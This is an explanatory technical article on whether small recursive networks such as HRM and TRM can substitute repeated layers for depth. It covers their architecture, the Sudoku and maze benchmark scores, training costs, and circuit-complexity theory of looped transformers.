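# Can one small network, applied repeatedly, replace depth on reasoning puzzles?

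## What does it mean to replace depth with repetition?

A recursive reasoning network is a neural network that applies the same few layers many times to an internal state before it gives an answer. Most modern networks instead pass data once through a long stack of layers, each with its own weights. Since 2025, researchers have trained small recursive networks to solve hard Sudoku, find long routes through mazes and complete some of the abstract grid puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmarks. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, which has 27 million parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) followed with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), whose main versions have 5 to 7 million.

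These results could be read broadly to mean that repetition can give a network the same benefits that others get from having many layers. Whether that is true depends on which networks are compared, and comparing them requires defining a few terms.

### Layers, weights and repeats

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A layer is one stage of calculation that takes in a list of vectors, one for each position of the input (such as each of the 81 cells in a Sudoku), and outputs a revised list of the same shape. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer layer has two parts. Self-attention mixes information between positions, so one cell's vector can include information from the others. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A block is one layer, or a short series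 of layers used as a unit. Depth is the number of layers an input passes through in sequence before the network produces an answer.

Weight sharing, or tying, means using one set of weights at several points in that sequence. Carried to its limit, it turns the stack into a loop:

h(r+1) = F(h(r), x)

Here x is the encoded puzzle and F is the shared block. The latent state h(r) is the set of vectors that the network carries from one repeat to the next without printing them as text. In the survey *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) write the basic loop without x and treat feeding x in again at each repeat as an extension, which HRM and TRM both use. In the literature, "recursion", "looping" and "recurrence" mostly mean the same thing.

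Effective depth counts every layer application in sequence, including repeats. Jolicoeur-Martineau counts one round of TRM as having an effective depth of 42 because it applies two shared layers 21 times. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) approximates the size of a transformer layer whose vectors have length d as 12d² parameters, with 4d² in the attention part and 8d² in the feed-forward part. At TRM's vector length of 512, that is roughly 3.1 million per layer, so two shared layers need about 6.3 million parameters and 42 distinct layers need about 132 million. Sharing layers saves only storage, since both networks carry out 42 layer applications and do about the same amount of computation at equal width.

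Some models loop only their middle layers and keep a few ordinary layers at either end, each of which counts once toward effective depth. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* holds effective depth at 20, with 4 ordinary layers and 16 applications of looped ones. Networks that loop the middle 2, 4 or 8 times have about 61%, 41% or 31% as many parameters as the unlooped network.

### Why some answers need steps in order

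In a 4×4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2×2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4. A blank cell is forced when its row, column and box together already hold the other three digits. The left grid has four clues. Suppose a solver fills in all the forced cells at once, then checks again for the next round. The right grid shows the round in which each blank becomes forced, with # marking the clues.

```
  puzzle            round
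 . . | 3 .         1 2 | # 3
 . 4 | . .         2 # | 4 5
 ----+----         ----+----
 2 . | . .         # 2 | 5 4
 . . | . 3         2 1 | 3 #
```

The second cell of the bottom row must be 1, because its column holds a 4, its box a 2 and its row a 3. That 1 forces a 4 into the bottom left corner, and the 4 forces a 2 into the third cell of the bottom row. The 2 forces a 1 into the cell two rows above it. The last cell of that row is not forced until round five, when it must be 2.

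Working on all cells in parallel does not shorten the chain. If each layer carried out one round, the network would need five layers, and a three-layer network would stop with four cells still open. But the rule is the same in every round, so five distinct layers would each have to learn it from the same examples, while a shared layer would have to learn it only once. This is the basic reason to expect recursion to suit puzzles.

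This picture is simplified. A layer may learn a stronger rule than this one and finish sooner. Hard 9×9 puzzles also reach a point where no remaining cell is forced, and a conventional solver then has to guess a digit, follow the consequences and undo the guess if they lead to a contradiction.

### Three comparisons

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small transformers to add up lists of three-digit numbers and give only the total. They used blocks of 1, 2 or 3 layers, applied either once or repeatedly to reach an effective depth of 12. They also trained an ordinary network with 12 distinct layers. Accuracy on sums of 32 numbers was as follows:

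| Distinct layers | Applied once | Repeated to effective depth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 38.8% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 60.7% | 96.6% |
| 12 | 100.0% | no repeats needed |

Networks in the same row have the same number of parameters. Repeating a single layer takes it from 0.0% to 99.6%, but also uses twelve times the computation. The gain shows that depth helps on this task. It doesn't show whether distinct layers would have helped more.

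Only the comparison between the right-hand column and the 100.0% in the bottom row tests whether repetition can replace depth, because these networks have equal effective depth. Recursion therefore adds no computation and only removes parameters. One layer repeated twelve times has one twelfth of the weights and scores 0.4 percentage points lower. Strictly, repetition keeps the depth and might replace the separate set of weights at each level. Even a tie would favour repetition, since the looped network needs far less storage. Addition is a favourable case, though, because repeating a short procedure solves it. Le and colleagues warn that benefits at a fixed parameter count may not extend to a fixed depth.

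Comparing a small recursive network with a large pretrained language model doesn't isolate the effect of repeated layers, because neither network is a copy of the other with the weights untied. Jolicoeur-Martineau, for example, reports 87.4% for TRM on a set of hard Sudokus and 0.0% for DeepSeek R1, a language model from early 2025 with 671 billion parameters. Almost everything differs between the two. TRM was trained only on Sudoku and outputs a finished grid, whereas R1 is a general text model that received the puzzles as prompts. Such a result can show that a small specialist beats a large generalist at a narrow task, but not that repeated layers are the reason.

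### Earlier networks with shared layers

Looped networks were used on Sudoku before HRM and TRM. In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) gave each of the 81 cells a vector and had cells in the same row, column or box exchange messages, using the same functions at every step and about 201,000 parameters. They fed the clues in again at each step so that the state did not have to preserve them. After training with 32 steps, the network solved 94.1% of puzzles with only 17 clues, and 96.6% when run for 64 steps. The same design with a single step solved none, and even puzzles with 33 clues took about ten steps. This is good evidence that Sudoku requires many sequential steps. However, the one-step and 32-step networks had the same number of parameters, and Palm and colleagues did not train a 32-step version with separate weights at each step. They also built into the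 network which cells constrain each other.

In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) extended looping to the transformer, using one block that revises every position repeatedly and a learned rule for when each position stops. On bAbI, a collection of 20 kinds of simple question about short stories, average error fell from 22.1% for a standard transformer to 0.29%. The ability to carry out long chains of steps is unlikely to explain all of this improvement, since Palm and colleagues had found that one step of their own network was enough for bAbI, and the standard transformer overfitted. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared shared and distinct layers at the same depth on language tasks. Twelve shared layers averaged 80.1 points against 81.6 for twelve distinct ones, with 12 million parameters instead of 89 million. In a second setting, with larger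 word vectors, the gap was 2.5 points. Most of the loss came from sharing the feed-forward weights, while sharing only the attention weights lowered scores little or not at all. *ALBERT* also shows that a model with fewer parameters can need more computation. Its largest version had about 70% of the parameters of the earlier model BERT-large and beat it, but processed training data about three times more slowly because its layers were much wider.

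### The test puzzles and their scores

Most recent work uses the same few tasks. One is Sudoku-Extreme, which Wang and colleagues compiled from standard collections and from puzzles that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. A fast conventional solver backtracks 22 times per puzzle on average, compared with 0.45 times for the handmade puzzles in another benchmark, Sudoku-Bench. The usual version of Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles (*Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025) gives 422,786). Developers commonly expand the training set with up to 1,000 copies of each puzzle, reshuffled in ways that preserve the rules of Sudoku.

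Sudoku-Extreme also has a full version with 3.83 million training puzzles, which *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) uses. The two versions are easy to mix up, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the model was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer single-pass transformer of HRM's size, which applies each layer once and then answers. It solved no test puzzles after training on 1,000 examples and 16.9% after training on the full set.

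Maze-Hard contains 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes, each 30×30 with a shortest route longer than 110 steps. The task is to find a shortest route. A search that spreads outward from the start one cell at a time takes as many steps as the route is long, so here too the work has a natural order.

For both tasks the score is exact accuracy, the share of puzzles in which every cell of the answer is correct. A network that filled each of the 64 blanks in a 17-clue Sudoku correctly with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, would solve only about 53% of such puzzles. A modest improvement per cell can therefore raise the score sharply. On mazes, a network may also lose credit for a valid answer, because a maze can have several shortest routes while the answer key contains only one, as *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out. For this reason *Flow Reasoning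 Models* (2026) prefers Maze-Unique, a variant in which each maze has a single solution.

All Sudokus obey the same rules, so a network can learn one procedure and reuse it, but every ARC-AGI task has its own rule. The solver gets two or three pairs of grids, each up to 30×30 cells in ten colours. It must work out the transformation that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to one or two new inputs. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019 and has 400 training and 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires more reasoning steps per task. It has 1,360 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*: 1,000 for training and 120 in each of a public, a semi-private and a private evaluation set. People take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 for an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next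 benchmark in the series.

The choice of evaluation set matters for ARC-AGI scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report record scores only on the semi-private and private sets, to limit overfitting and leaks. Jolicoeur-Martineau's ARC-AGI scores for TRM come from the public sets.

The standard ARC-AGI score is pass@2, which counts a test input as solved if either of two submitted grids is correct in every cell. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026), a recursive model trained on ARC-AGI-1 scored 53.0% with one attempt and 59.5% with two. A network can run many more than two times to produce the two grids. Wang and colleagues ran HRM on 1,000 altered copies of each test input, including rotated, flipped and recoloured ones, reversed the alteration in each answer, and submitted the two most common grids.

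## How does a tiny recursive network solve a puzzle?

TRM is a simplified version of the earlier HRM and is easier to follow. For each puzzle, it uses three sets of vectors: x encodes the puzzle and never changes, y holds the current answer, and z is a latent state that serves as working space. A single two-layer network repeatedly revises z and y.

### Encoding the puzzle

A grid enters the network as a list of symbols, read row by row. A 9×9 Sudoku gives 81 symbols, with 0 for a blank, so the top row of the 4×4 puzzle above would be 0, 0, 3, 0. As Shakhvalieva and colleagues describe, a Maze-Hard grid gives 900 symbols of five kinds: wall, free cell, start, goal and path. A lookup table, trained along with the other weights, replaces each symbol with a vector of 512 numbers, and these vectors make up x.

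Both y and z have the same shape as x. According to *Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026), which describes the released TRM code in detail, they start as fixed random vectors that are the same for every cell and every puzzle, so y initially contains no guess. The code also puts 16 extra positions in front of the cells, which makes 97 positions for a Sudoku. The extra positions hold no part of the grid, but the network can use them as additional space, and one of them carries the signal used to decide when to stop.

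### One supervision step

The network uses the same weights to revise both the latent state z and the answer y. It takes the sum x + y + z to produce a new z, and y + z to produce a new y. The two tasks differ only in whether the input includes x, and Jolicoeur-Martineau found that this was enough to distinguish them. Because x is left out when the network revises y, the clues can influence the answer only through z.

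Each layer adds the output of its mixing part to that part's input, then rescales every vector to the same length, about 22.6. It does the same after the feed-forward part. Without some control like this, hundreds of repeats could make the numbers grow without limit or shrink toward zero.

TRM updates z six times and then y once. This makes one cycle, and a supervision step consists of three cycles. In outline:

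```
y, z = y_start, z_start
for step in 1 to 16:               # supervision steps
    for cycle in 1 to 3:           # gradients only in cycle 3
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x + y + z)
        y = net(y + z)
    answer = output_head(y)        # one symbol per cell
    q = halting_head(y)            # above 0: probably correct
    if training:
        update the weights from the errors in answer and q
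        if q > 0: stop
```

The comment about gradients applies only to training. A gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the error. To calculate it, the computer works backwards through the network, using the intermediate results of every layer application, which must be kept in memory. TRM skips this calculation for the first two cycles, whose only purpose is to give the third a better y and z to start from. Even so, the hardware ran out of memory when Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of z updates per cycle from 6 to 12.

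After the third cycle, the output head, a single linear layer, scores every symbol in every cell, and the highest score decides the digit. Every supervision step therefore produces a complete grid, though much of it may still be wrong. Training compares the grid with the solution, updates the weights, and passes y and z to the next step as starting values. Because gradients do not flow back into the previous step, the network learns to improve whatever y and z it receives, rather than learning a 16-step procedure as a whole. This is why running the same step again can help.

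### Deciding when to stop

The halting head is another linear layer, which reads y at the first of the extra positions and outputs one number, q. Training raises q when the whole grid is correct and lowers it when any cell is wrong. A q above 0 means the estimated chance that the puzzle is solved is more than 50%.

During training, a puzzle leaves the batch once q rises above 0, and a new puzzle takes its place. This keeps the network from running 16 steps on a grid it has already completed. Under a similar rule in HRM, Sudoku-Extreme puzzles stay for fewer than two steps on average. Training sometimes sets a random minimum number of steps so that the network also trains on longer runs.

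The standard evaluation ignores q and runs all 16 steps. Evaluation can also stop early, and *Speed is Confidence* (2026) describes TRM's test-time loop that way. On Sudoku, q is good enough to rely on. Illouz trained a TRM that solved 859 of 1,000 randomly chosen test puzzles. At the last step, the halting head rejected 140 of the 141 wrong grids and none of the correct ones. Judging correctness is relatively easy in Sudoku because checking a finished grid takes far less work than finding it.

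### Counting the layers

The effective depth of 42 per supervision step comes from three cycles of 6 + 1 network applications, each through two layers:

3 × (6 + 1) × 2 = 42

Over 16 steps the total is 672 layer applications, but it varies between TRMs with the number of z updates. Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, give 42 layer applications per step for the Sudoku model but 30 for the version with attention, or 480 over 16 steps. The attention version has fewer because it runs four z updates per cycle instead of the six in Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports using four by accident in an attempt to replicate that paper, because the public code contained that value.

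TRM applies layers 672 times in sequence to produce an answer at test time. During training, gradients run through only the last cycle of one supervision step, which is 14 layer applications. TRM therefore also differs from an ordinary 672-layer network with tied weights, which learns from gradients that run through its full depth.

### How HRM differs

HRM has the same outer loop of up to 16 supervision steps, but two networks inside it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes them as transformers of identical design, each with four layers and vectors of length 512. The low-level module updates a state z_L from x, z_L and a second state, z_H. The high-level module updates z_H from z_L and z_H, and the answer comes from z_H. In TRM's terms, z_L is z and z_H is y. The low-level module runs twice for each run of the high-level module, and this whole cycle runs twice per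 supervision step. Over 16 steps, the effective depth is therefore 4 × (2 + 1) × 2 × 16 = 384 layers.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct layers | 8, in two modules | 2 |
| Updates per cycle | 2 low-level, 1 high-level | 6 of z, 1 of y |
| Cycles per supervision step | 2 | 3 |
| Layer applications per supervision step | 24 | 42 |
| Of these, with gradients | 8 | 14 |
| Layer applications over 16 steps | 384 | 672 |

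Wang and colleagues introduced the two speeds because when a network repeats one update, each repeat tends to change the state less than the last, until further repeats do almost nothing. In HRM, every high-level update changes the conditions under which the low-level module works, so the low-level state starts changing again. Wang and colleagues call this "hierarchical convergence".

They also needed a cheap way to train the loop, and chose to calculate gradients through only the last update of each module. Their justification assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, a value that another update would leave unchanged. If s* is a fixed point of an update F with weights θ, so that s* = F(s*, θ), the implicit function theorem gives the effect of the weights on it:

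ds*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

Here J measures how a small change in the state alters the next state. When the effects of that change die away over repeated updates, the inverse equals the series I + J + J² + …, where each successive term carries the change through one more update. The one-step gradient keeps only I. For example, let F(s) = 0.5s + θ. Repeating this update brings s to 2θ, so raising θ by 1 eventually raises s by 2. The one-step gradient gives 1, which has the right sign but is half as large as it should be. With many dimensions, the direction can also be wrong.

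The other argument for the design came from neuroscience. The brain processes information at several levels and speeds, and Wang and colleagues looked for a similar division in the trained HRM. They measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a set of states varies in. It was 89.95 for the high-level state and 30.22 for the low-level one, a ratio of about 3, compared with about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. In an untrained HRM the two values were almost equal, so the division develops during training. This does not show that the division helps to solve puzzles, and Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

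Jolicoeur-Martineau rejected both arguments. HRM makes only four updates before the two used to calculate gradients, and the state is not guaranteed to have settled by then. The plot that Wang and colleagues offer as evidence comes from a run with seven cycles of seven low-level updates each, but the experiments used two cycles of two. Even in the longer run, the states were still changing. TRM avoids the problem by calculating gradients through all seven updates of its last cycle. This requires no theorem and accounts for a large part of TRM's advantage in accuracy.

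Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried a solver that does iterate towards a fixed point, and found it slower and less accurate. That result has not held in general. *FPRM*, a later single-state model built around such a solver, reaches 94.2% on Sudoku-Extreme and 87.0% on Maze-Hard, though with a limit of 35,000 iterations per puzzle. The objection to assuming a fixed point after a handful of updates is a good one, but solvers that iterate towards one can evidently work.

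Jolicoeur-Martineau complained that the brain analogy made it hard to see which parts of HRM helped, particularly as the HRM paper had no table of results with parts removed. A simpler reading is that z_H is the current answer and z_L is scratch space. When Jolicoeur-Martineau decoded both states for one Sudoku, z_H gave a completed grid and z_L a jumble of repeated digits. If the two levels needed different kinds of processing, giving each its own network should have helped, but in TRM two separate networks scored 82.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, against 87.4% for one shared network with half the parameters.

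### How many states does the network need?

If hierarchy is not the reason for having two states, something else has to be, and Jolicoeur-Martineau tested other numbers on Sudoku-Extreme:

| States carried forward | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|
| One (z only) | 71.9% |
| Two (y and z) | 87.4% |
| Seven (y and six separate z states) | 77.6% |

In the one-state version, every update includes x and the output head reads z directly. In the seven-state version, each of the six latent updates in a cycle writes to its own z. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the network has to store both its current answer and how it got there, so with only one state the answer takes up room that the reasoning needs, while splitting z into six parts serves no purpose.

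Later experiments make this explanation doubtful. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained a plain one-state version that solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 52.5% and 57.4% of the test puzzles in two runs. A network that was short of room should have struggled with the training puzzles too, but this one had plenty of room and used it to memorise. They suggest that y helps because it changes only once in every seven updates and because nothing reaches the output except through it, both of which make memorising harder.

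To test the idea, they built the slowness into a single state s. Each number in s is a running average of the network's outputs:

s ← (1 − a)s + a · net(s + x)

(The full version also rescales s before adding x.) The rate a varies across the 512 numbers, from 1, where a number copies the latest output, to 1/49, where it changes very gradually. The output head reads only the slower half of the numbers. With the same number of parameters and layer applications as TRM, this model reached 92.1%, compared with 88.3% for TRM under nearly the same training recipe. Both figures are averages over two runs, taken at the best point in training.

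Mohamud and Ravanelli removed the second state in a different way. Their model keeps one state and picks one of its two layers at random for each application. It solved 87.2% of the test puzzles with 672 layer applications, while their rerun of TRM solved 87.6%, so two states are not essential. The successful designs all make it harder to memorise a training set of only 1,000 puzzles, and a separate answer state seems to be one of several ways to do that.

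z may also play a smaller role in TRM than Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison with a chain of thought implies. Illouz took puzzles that TRM had failed, replaced either y or z with random vectors in the cells the network had to fill, and let the recursion continue. After one supervision step, z was further from its original trajectory when y had been replaced than when z itself had been. The network apparently largely recomputes z from the puzzle and the current answer, y, so y carries most of the memory from step to step.

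### Scores on Sudoku and mazes

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained two versions of TRM, which differ in how they mix information between positions. One uses self-attention, as HRM does. The other replaces it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network applied across the positions. For each benchmark, training started from scratch. The exact accuracies were:

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
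|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM with MLP | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (maze) | 87.4% | 0.0% |

The version of TRM that does best on Sudoku fails on every maze. Both versions use the same recursive scheme, so the reason must lie in the block they repeat.

Attention recalculates from the vectors how much each position should draw on every other, whereas an MLP across positions learns fixed connections in training and applies them to every puzzle. Fixed connections suit Sudoku, where a cell always has the same 20 others in its row, column and box. Palm and colleagues wired these connections into their network by hand, but the MLP can learn them. In a maze, the cells that matter to each other depend on where the walls are. Fixed connections also mean that something learned about a corridor in one corner does not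 automatically apply in another. A matrix linking every cell to every other has 6,561 entries for a Sudoku and 810,000 for a 30×30 maze, with only 1,000 training mazes to learn them from. Jolicoeur-Martineau likewise suspects that the MLP has too much capacity on large grids and the wrong built-in assumptions.

The choice of block also explains part of the Sudoku result. The best TRM beats HRM by 32.4 percentage points, but HRM uses attention and the best TRM does not. The TRM with attention beats HRM by 19.7 points. The other 12.7 come from replacing attention with a block that suits a small grid with a fixed layout. The block is well engineered, but it is fitted to the task and limits the network to grids of the size it was trained on.

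More repeats do not explain the gap either. Jolicoeur-Martineau ran a shorter TRM with 20 layer applications per supervision step, or 320 in total, compared with HRM's 384. It still scored 81.9% with the MLP block. Raising TRM's count from 42 to 72 per step lowered its score from 87.4% to 84.2%. HRM's score rose from 55.0% at 24 per step to 61.6% at 48, then fell to 57.5% at 168.

Other groups have reproduced the Sudoku score. Mohamud and Ravanelli got 87.6%, and Illouz got 86.5% on the full test set. Glass and colleagues reached 88.3% at the best point in training, but their two runs fell to 70.0% and 84.6% by the end, while accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. A TRM score can therefore depend a good deal on when training stops.

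The maze score has a different problem. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper describes adding rotated and mirrored copies of each maze to the training set. Where a maze has several shortest routes, the program that made the answer key chooses between them by a fixed rule. If that rule were to go right rather than down, the marked route in a mirrored copy would go left rather than down, and the network would learn from answers that contradict the test key. When Glass and colleagues trained TRM on such copies, it solved 11.7% of the test mazes, compared with 84.6% without them. After they recalculated the route for every copy with the original rule, TRM reached 94.5% at its best, averaged over two runs.

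The published 85.3% is so close to 84.6% that the original run may well have used no copies, despite the description. Wang and colleagues say they used none for HRM's mazes. Correctly labelled copies improved TRM by about 10 points, nearly as much as its 10.8-point lead over HRM in the table.

### What training costs

TRM's weights fit in about 20 megabytes, but training them takes a lot of computation. In the Sudoku runs of Glass and colleagues, training made 65,104 weight updates, each after one supervision step on a batch of 768 puzzles. Counted per puzzle, that is about 50 million supervision steps, or 50,000 for each of the 1,000 original puzzles, spread over their reshuffled copies. Each step applies layers 42 times, so the total is about 2.1 billion layer applications, not counting the gradient calculations.

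Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that Sudoku training runs generally took less than 36 hours on one L40S, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Maze runs took less than 24 hours on four of them, or less than 96 GPU-hours. In the blog tutorial *Tiny Recursive Model (TRM)*, Vizuara reran the Sudoku training on the same type of GPU in 26 hours. Mazes need more compute because they have eleven times as many cells, and attention compares every pair of positions. *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* also reports longer training on mazes for comparable small models, with averages on eight MI210 GPUs of about 1 hour for Sudoku-Extreme and 15 hours for Maze-Hard.

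Calculating gradients through only part of the loop shortens training. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a recursive model on Sudoku-Extreme took 2 hours on eight RTX 4090 cards, compared with 19 hours for a plain looped transformer on the same hardware.

Solving a puzzle also takes more computation than TRM's parameter count suggests. For a single Sudoku, TRM does roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through a network with 672 distinct layers of the same width, which would have about 2.1 billion parameters.

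## Can a repeated block compute what a deep stack can?

A looped network is a deep network whose layers repeat the same weights, so a stack of 42 distinct layers can compute anything that two shared layers applied 21 times can. The converse is harder to establish. There may be no shared weights that compute what a given deep stack does, or such weights may exist but training may never find them. The theorems below mostly concern whether such weights exist, and their proofs construct them by hand.

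### The limit on a fixed number of layers

Theorists usually measure a transformer's power by comparing it with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the class TC0 as the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input.

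A transformer with a fixed number of layers fits inside this class. Its attention takes weighted averages over all n positions, and a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can calculate these averages if the network stores each number with about log n bits of precision. Similar circuits can do the rest of the layer's work. Joining the circuits for all the layers still gives a constant depth, so a longer input makes the whole circuit wider but not deeper. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that with a constant number of bits, transformers drop to a weaker class that lacks majority gates.

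TC0 includes multiplication, division and sorting, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) points out. It probably does not include deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) takes this as evidence that a transformer of bounded depth cannot answer that question directly. Connectivity's exclusion from TC0 rests on unproved conjectures. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has even shown that TC0 is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

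The limit also applies only when inputs can grow without bound. Because a 9×9 Sudoku has a fixed size, a single finite circuit can solve all 9×9 Sudokus. The TC0 limit therefore cannot explain why the 8-layer single-pass model compared with HRM solved none after training on 1,000 puzzles. The theory can provide an estimate of how much more depth a network needs as its puzzles get larger.

### Crossing a maze in 110 rounds or 7

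You can find out whether the goal of a maze is reachable by marking the start and then, in each round, marking every free cell next to a marked one. The marks spread one cell per round, so if the shortest route has 110 steps, they take 110 rounds to reach the goal.

A faster method gives every cell a list of the cells it can reach. The list starts with the cell itself and its neighbours. In each round, every cell adds the lists of all the cells on its own list, which doubles the distance covered. Seven rounds are enough, because 2⁷ = 128.

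| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered by passing marks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Distance covered by doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

Doubling requires much more of the repeated block than passing marks does. To pass marks, the block only has to read four neighbouring cells and store one bit per cell. Recovering the route as well requires each cell to store the round in which its mark arrived, and the network must then trace these numbers back from the goal, which takes another 110 rounds. To double, the block must fetch information from distant cells, and which cells it needs depends on the walls. It must also store up to 900 yes-or-no entries for each of the 900 cells in a 30×30 maze, or up to 810,000 in total. TRM has 512 numbers per cell, so some of those numbers would have to hold several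 entries.

If one layer application moves a mark by one cell, TRM has more than enough layer applications to run the slow method. The method needs 220 rounds to spread the marks and trace the route. The version of TRM with attention performs 480 layer applications over its 16 supervision steps, so those rounds would take about eight steps.

Attention can triple the distance covered with each layer, rather than only doubling it. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide connectivity in any graph where connected points are at most 3^L steps apart. Each point keeps a list of the points within a certain distance. Two points can attend to each other if their lists overlap, so they can be up to twice that distance apart. One then passes its list to the other, which extends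 the reach to three times the distance. Five layers would therefore cover 243 steps. When the weights are non-negative, the limit is exact, because any choice of weights fails on some graph with a distance of 3^L + 1. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, show that a network with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead as it searches, so ten layers would cover 129 steps. Both results rely on vectors whose length grows in proportion to the number of points in the graph.

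A wide network could solve the maze in a few layers, while a narrow one can make up for its small memory by running many simple rounds. A long route therefore doesn't prove that a network needs hundreds of layers.

### Repeats that grow with the logarithm

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a looped transformer can carry out the doubling method with weights that stay the same for graphs of every size. Their network has 17 ordinary layers, a two-layer block that it repeats about log₂ n times for a graph of n points, and one final layer. Let B(i, j) mean that the network has found a route from i to j. Each repeat then applies two rules:

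```
C(i,k,j)    = B(i,k) and B(k,j)
new B(i,j)  = C(i,k,j) for at least one k
```

The rules are the same in every round, so this task suits a shared block very well. A graph with 900 points needs ten repeats, or 38 layer applications in all, and doubling its size adds only one more repeat. But the construction uses n³ extra positions to hold the values of C, which is 729 million for a 900-cell maze, while TRM adds only 16. The theorem shows what repetition can do in principle, but TRM can't be running this algorithm on Maze-Hard.

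Merrill and Sabharwal also cover tasks in which a machine with a fixed number of states reads a sequence, such as finding the final order of five cups after n shuffles. The network can combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then combine the pairs, and repeat until one result is left. Their looped version repeats an eight-layer block log₂ n times and adds nine layers, while a version with separate weights at each level needs only 4 log₂ n + 5 layers. For 1,024 shuffles, that is 89 layer applications against 45, though neither figure is a proven minimum. A layer with its own weights can have its position in the stack built into them, but the shared block has to compute which round it is in, which adds depth.

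Adding width is much less effective than adding depth. A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. It also stays inside TC0 if it uses a chain of thought, the text a language model writes before answering, whose length grows only logarithmically.

Repeating a block adds sequential depth. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) matches looped transformers with circuits whose depth is proportional to the number of loops. Le and colleagues describe an exact version of this correspondence for networks with polynomially many extra positions. Without more repeats, those positions don't get a network out of TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) adds that reusing one set of weights leads to circuits with shorter descriptions. In these results, a loop can match the depth of a stack, but its weights specify less about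 what happens at each level.

Doubling probably doesn't work for some chains. Horn clauses are rules of the form "if A and B hold, then so does C". Under a standard conjecture, no transformer with a logarithmic number of repeats can always tell whether a set of such rules is consistent. Two stretches of a maze route join easily because each step depends on one earlier fact, but a Horn clause may need several facts, each from a different chain. Forced cells in Sudoku seem closer to Horn clauses, since each depends on several other cells. A network may therefore need many rounds to solve large Sudokus.

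### Packing a stack into one layer

Saunshi and colleagues give a general method for turning a stack into a loop. Given a transformer with L layers, of which R are distinct, the method builds one wide layer that contains all R side by side and applies it L times. A counter in each vector records the round and switches on the matching layer, so round five, for example, uses whichever layer the original network used fifth. The construction turns off the other feed-forward parts by subtracting a large constant from their inputs, which makes their units output zero. It directs the unwanted attention heads to a dummy position that contains only zeros.

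If the original vectors have length d, the new ones have length d + R + 2. The wide layer needs R times as many attention heads and feed-forward units, plus extra units whose number grows with L. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the original network stay within a fixed range.

For a stack of 42 distinct layers at TRM's width, the method lengthens the vectors only from 512 to 556 numbers. But the single layer has to hold all of the roughly 132 million weights and run them all in every round, which takes about 42 times the arithmetic of the original stack. The theorem proves that a loop can copy any stack of this kind, but it gives no reason to expect that 6 million weights could copy 132 million, unless the stack was already repeating a few layers.

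Saunshi and colleagues prove that far smaller loops are enough for particular tasks. One layer can combine n elements of any finite group in about log₂ n rounds. A group is a set of moves in which any two combine into another move in the set, such as the 60 even shuffles of five cups. For a sequence of 1,024 shuffles, their formulas give ten rounds, vectors of 51 numbers and 3,636 feed-forward units. There are 3,600 possible pairs of shuffles, so the layer has room for a complete table of how they combine and can use it in every round. Ten rounds is far below the 89 layer applications above, partly because this block is allowed to change with the length of the sequence, while Merrill and Sabharwal's is not.

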